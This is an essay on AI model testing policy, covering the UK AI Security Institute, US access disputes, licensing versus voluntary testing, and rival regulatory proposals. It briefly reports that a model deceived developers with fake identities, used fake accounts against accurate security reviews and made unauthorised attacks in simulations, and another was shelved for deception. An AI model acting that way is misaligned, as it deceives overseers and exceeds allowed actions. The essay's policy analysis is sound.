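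But if laws take a long time to make, ministers have a reason to start drafting them early. Suppose a law takes three years to draft and bring into force. If ministers spend two years testing before they start drafting, the law would take effect after five. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 34 times as long during those two extra years. Ministers could instead test and draft at the same time, using what they learn from the tests to shape the draft. Bailey may not object, since he never said how long work on a framework should wait.

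Testing could also reduce the pressure on politicians to legislate, because they can point to AISI when somebody asks for a law. Labour's promised law has still not appeared, although it's hard to show that AISI's work contributed to the delay.

Bailey's international argument is perhaps his best, because countries that disagree about fines and liability may still agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a network. AISI and its American counterpart have already tested a Chinese model together. Banking also offers a precedent. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from many countries, has agreed on standards for bank capital since the 1980s without power to enforce them. However, those standards matter because each country writes them into its own rules. A shared test also requires each country's testers to have the model, and the American government objected to that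 in September 2026.

### Who gets to see the model

On 24 September, six days before Bailey's article, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. City AM published *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* the next morning (Koopman, 2026). The word "tells" is too strong, since the article describes a request to delay AISI's access rather than refuse it altogether.

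The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with allies. The official added that this had been the administration's policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American.

The report appears to be accurate. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The senior official had defended the policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

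Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It said that only a set of American organisations could use the model at first and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said the institute still had strong relationships with all the frontier developers.

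The dispute was short, since the Telegraph reported Washington's reversal on 11 October. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times. AISI was evaluating the latest models that month, which is consistent with the Telegraph's report.

Even a short delay could matter to a bank. Suppose American testers get a model eight weeks before it goes on sale and AISI gets it six weeks later. British defenders then have two weeks to look for weaknesses in their own systems, compared with eight for the Americans. The US government presumably agreed with Bailey that the danger crosses borders, and concluded that it should protect American systems first.

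A British law requiring a test before a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not yet offering it to British customers. If the British government had ordered Anthropic to hand over the model while the US government was asking it to wait, the company would probably have waited. A law would be more useful against a developer that sells a model in Britain but doesn't want anyone to test it.

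Any agreement on access, voluntary or not, also has to specify when developers must submit a model and which version. A developer can keep its promise and still make the test nearly worthless by sending the model two days before launch, or by sending only a version with every safeguard switched on. If every developer had to submit every model, AISI might not have enough people to test them all. Koopman mentions reports that several staff were already off work with stress.

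### Who can stop a release

Developers sometimes hold back a model voluntarily, even when doing so risks losing customers. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Tests showed that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

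Jackson gives OpenAI credit for this but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company made the decision itself. Any company makes money from having the best model on the market, which gives it a reason to judge its own model safe. Jackson thinks companies that are behind, such as Google and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns to catch up.

A good decision by one company is weak evidence that voluntary promises will protect the public. Suppose five developers each have a model that they ought to hold back, and each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, there is only a 59% chance that all five hold back. Competition probably makes the real chance lower, because the first launch puts pressure on the others to follow.

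GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, is a more troubling case because AISI had tested it before launch. The model was already on sale when AISI published its findings about the model's unauthorised attacks in simulations on 28 September. Jackson quotes findings that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team responsible for these tests, said it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. AISI had no power to delay the launch, whatever it knew beforehand.

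The American government found ways to delay launches, although it kept rejecting the idea that it should approve models. In May the Commerce Department agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of safety reviews like those the FDA uses to decide whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Other officials had to walk this back, as Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports. Trump also postponed an order that would have let the government review models before release. The technology industry had raised concerns at the last minute, according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*.

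*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was nevertheless deciding which companies could use some new models. It had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Anthropic had withdrawn its latest Mythos and Fable models after the government restricted their export over cybersecurity fears, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. Officials had ended up making licensing-style decisions even though they did not want a licensing system.

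Testing models before a regulatory framework exists creates a problem when a test reveals a dangerous one. The government will want to act, and if it has no law for the purpose, it will use whatever else it has, such as export controls or private pressure. Companies will struggle to predict what it will do. Senate Democrats made roughly this complaint in August, when they called Trump's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

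The informal approach was at least fast. But Britain would find it hard to copy, because the leading developers are mostly American and British ministers have much less to threaten them with.

### Who decides what counts as passing

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the standard that OpenAI itself had set. A developer that chooses its standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its model meets, so someone has to set the standard in advance, preferably someone other than the developer.

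Writing a standard is harder than it sounds. If the standard were that no model may take over a simulated company network, Mythos Preview would have failed in April, which would also have hurt the defenders who wanted to use it to find flaws. A standard for safeguards makes more sense. A model might pass if skilled testers spent 200 hours trying to make it help with an attack and failed. But somebody would still have to choose the number of hours, decide how skilled the testers must be and define what counts as help.

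Whoever sets the standard also has to balance two kinds of mistake. Suppose a model fails the test if it completes an attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run, and so ought to pass, would fail the test about 37% of the time. A more dangerous model that succeeds 60% of the time would pass the test about 17% of the time. If regulators lower the limit to four, they will catch more of the dangerous models but also hold up more of the acceptable ones. More attempts would reduce both errors, but they take time and money. The right balance depends on how much harm a bad model could do and how much people lose by waiting for a good one, so nobody can find it by running another test.

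Governments could also keep the standard secret. In August the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber risks and told a handful of companies at a meeting that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether officials apply the standard equally to companies they like and dislike.

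It helps to follow Bailey's method and settle a rule's purpose before designing it. If the purpose is to ensure that people can stop a model, testers might first measure how quickly companies can stop one today. A 35-second limit would be pointless if no company could meet it, and too generous if they could all stop a model in five. Testing can therefore come before the standard. But no model can fail a test until somebody sets the standard, and how much risk the public should accept is a regulatory decision, even if a company makes it.

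### A failed test a week before launch

A developer plans to launch a model in one week. AISI finds that a simple trick gets past the model's safeguards, and that the model then takes over a simulated bank network in six of ten attempts. The previous model succeeded in one. The developer needs four weeks to repair the safeguards and expects the model to earn £20m a week. A rival will launch something similar in three weeks.

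Under voluntary testing, AISI can tell the developer and the government the result, and the National Cyber Security Centre can warn the banks. The developer then decides whether to repair the model before launch. Repairing it would delay the launch by three weeks, cost the developer £60m in sales and let its rival go first. A careful company might accept that, but one running out of money might launch on time and promise to fix the problem later. AISI could put pressure on the developer by publishing the result, though the developer might then refuse to share its next model.

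If the law requires the test and a report to a regulator but sets no pass mark, the developer can't skip the test or hide the result. Once it has sent the report, though, it has complied and can launch on time unless the regulator has a separate power to restrict the model, as the European Commission has, and manages to use it within a week. The law still makes some difference, because if criminals later use the model against a bank, the regulator will have a document showing that the developer knew of the risk.

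Under licensing, the developer can't launch until a regulator agrees. The developer's repair takes four weeks and the regulator's new test takes two, so the model comes out five weeks late and the developer loses £100m. Its customers also have to wait, including banks that wanted to use the model to find flaws. If the rival is in a country without licences, attackers may have a similar model after three weeks anyway. If AISI's test was wrong, the delay had no benefit.

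| Regime | Can the developer skip the test? | If nobody does anything after the failure | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Yes | The model launches on time | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | No | The model launches on time | The developer, or a regulator with power to restrict the model |
| Licensing | No | The model does not launch | The regulator, by granting a licence |

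Mandatory testing is closer to voluntary testing than it sounds, because the developer can launch the model if the regulator is slow or undecided. Under licensing, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. This safeguard is valuable when a mistake would be permanent, as with releasing an open-weight model, but much less so when the main risk is poor gardening advice.

None of the three regimes, as described, stops the developer's own staff from using the model in the meantime. They could use it to help build its successor from the first day, which was what worried Bailey most. To prevent that, a licence would have to cover internal use as well as sale.

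### The rival proposals

Few people seem to have replied to Bailey directly. The newspapers mostly reported his article without arguing with it, and the two headlines that changed his meaning offered no different view. Jackson's article comes closest to a reply, although it appeared a day earlier. Jackson wanted a regulatory framework that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, and thought relying on the companies to keep making good decisions was "idiotic".

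This demand for binding rules on the models themselves has some unlikely supporters. In Britain, a Commons committee has complained that nobody has the legal power to stop a deployment. In the United States, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him in May to vet AI models before release. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Bannon has also warned for more than a year that AI may destroy jobs, which a cyber test would not address. MPs and campaigners may find it easier to ask for a delay because they don't lose money when a launch is late.

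Amodei has money at stake, and he also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

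Like Bailey, Amodei wants outsiders to test models, but he would write the tests into law from the beginning. He would also let the government intervene during training, long before a planned launch. He reasons that the size of the danger depends on people's choices, including whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Bailey's plan relies on developers being willing to do so, at least at first.

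Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind without a law. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones. That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require in some cases. He may think that a longer wait is right but that Anthropic can't do it unless its competitors have to wait too. If so, Anthropic's example shows that a voluntary promise can achieve only a little.

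David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that small competitors can't afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the academic Dave Karpf had raised a related doubt about Amodei's first essay on the subject. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Both critics distrust Amodei's position, but Karpf sees it as a reason to give companies less control, while Sacks was attacking a proposal for regulation.

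The charge of regulatory capture fits the compulsory outside test better than the waiting period. A test that costs £2m would hardly affect Anthropic but could ruin a company with £5m in the bank, so a law would need to exempt small developers, as California's largely does. The waiting period applies to a model much stronger than the ones before it, so it would first slow down whichever company was ahead, and in September Karpf thought that was Anthropic. Sacks has interests of his own, as an investor and as an adviser to a president who opposes robust regulation, so it seems more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden than to compare motives.

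Amodei's chances in Congress are uncertain. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill even if the White House dislikes it. Trump could still veto it.

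Governments and companies have meanwhile agreed on something much milder and closer to what Bailey proposed. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

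The Paris Call supports Bailey's belief that countries can agree on testing sooner than on law, but the countries reached agreement partly by leaving out the hard decisions. A developer that does not want to hand over a model can say that a test would not be appropriate, and a developer whose model fails a test has not promised to delay the launch.
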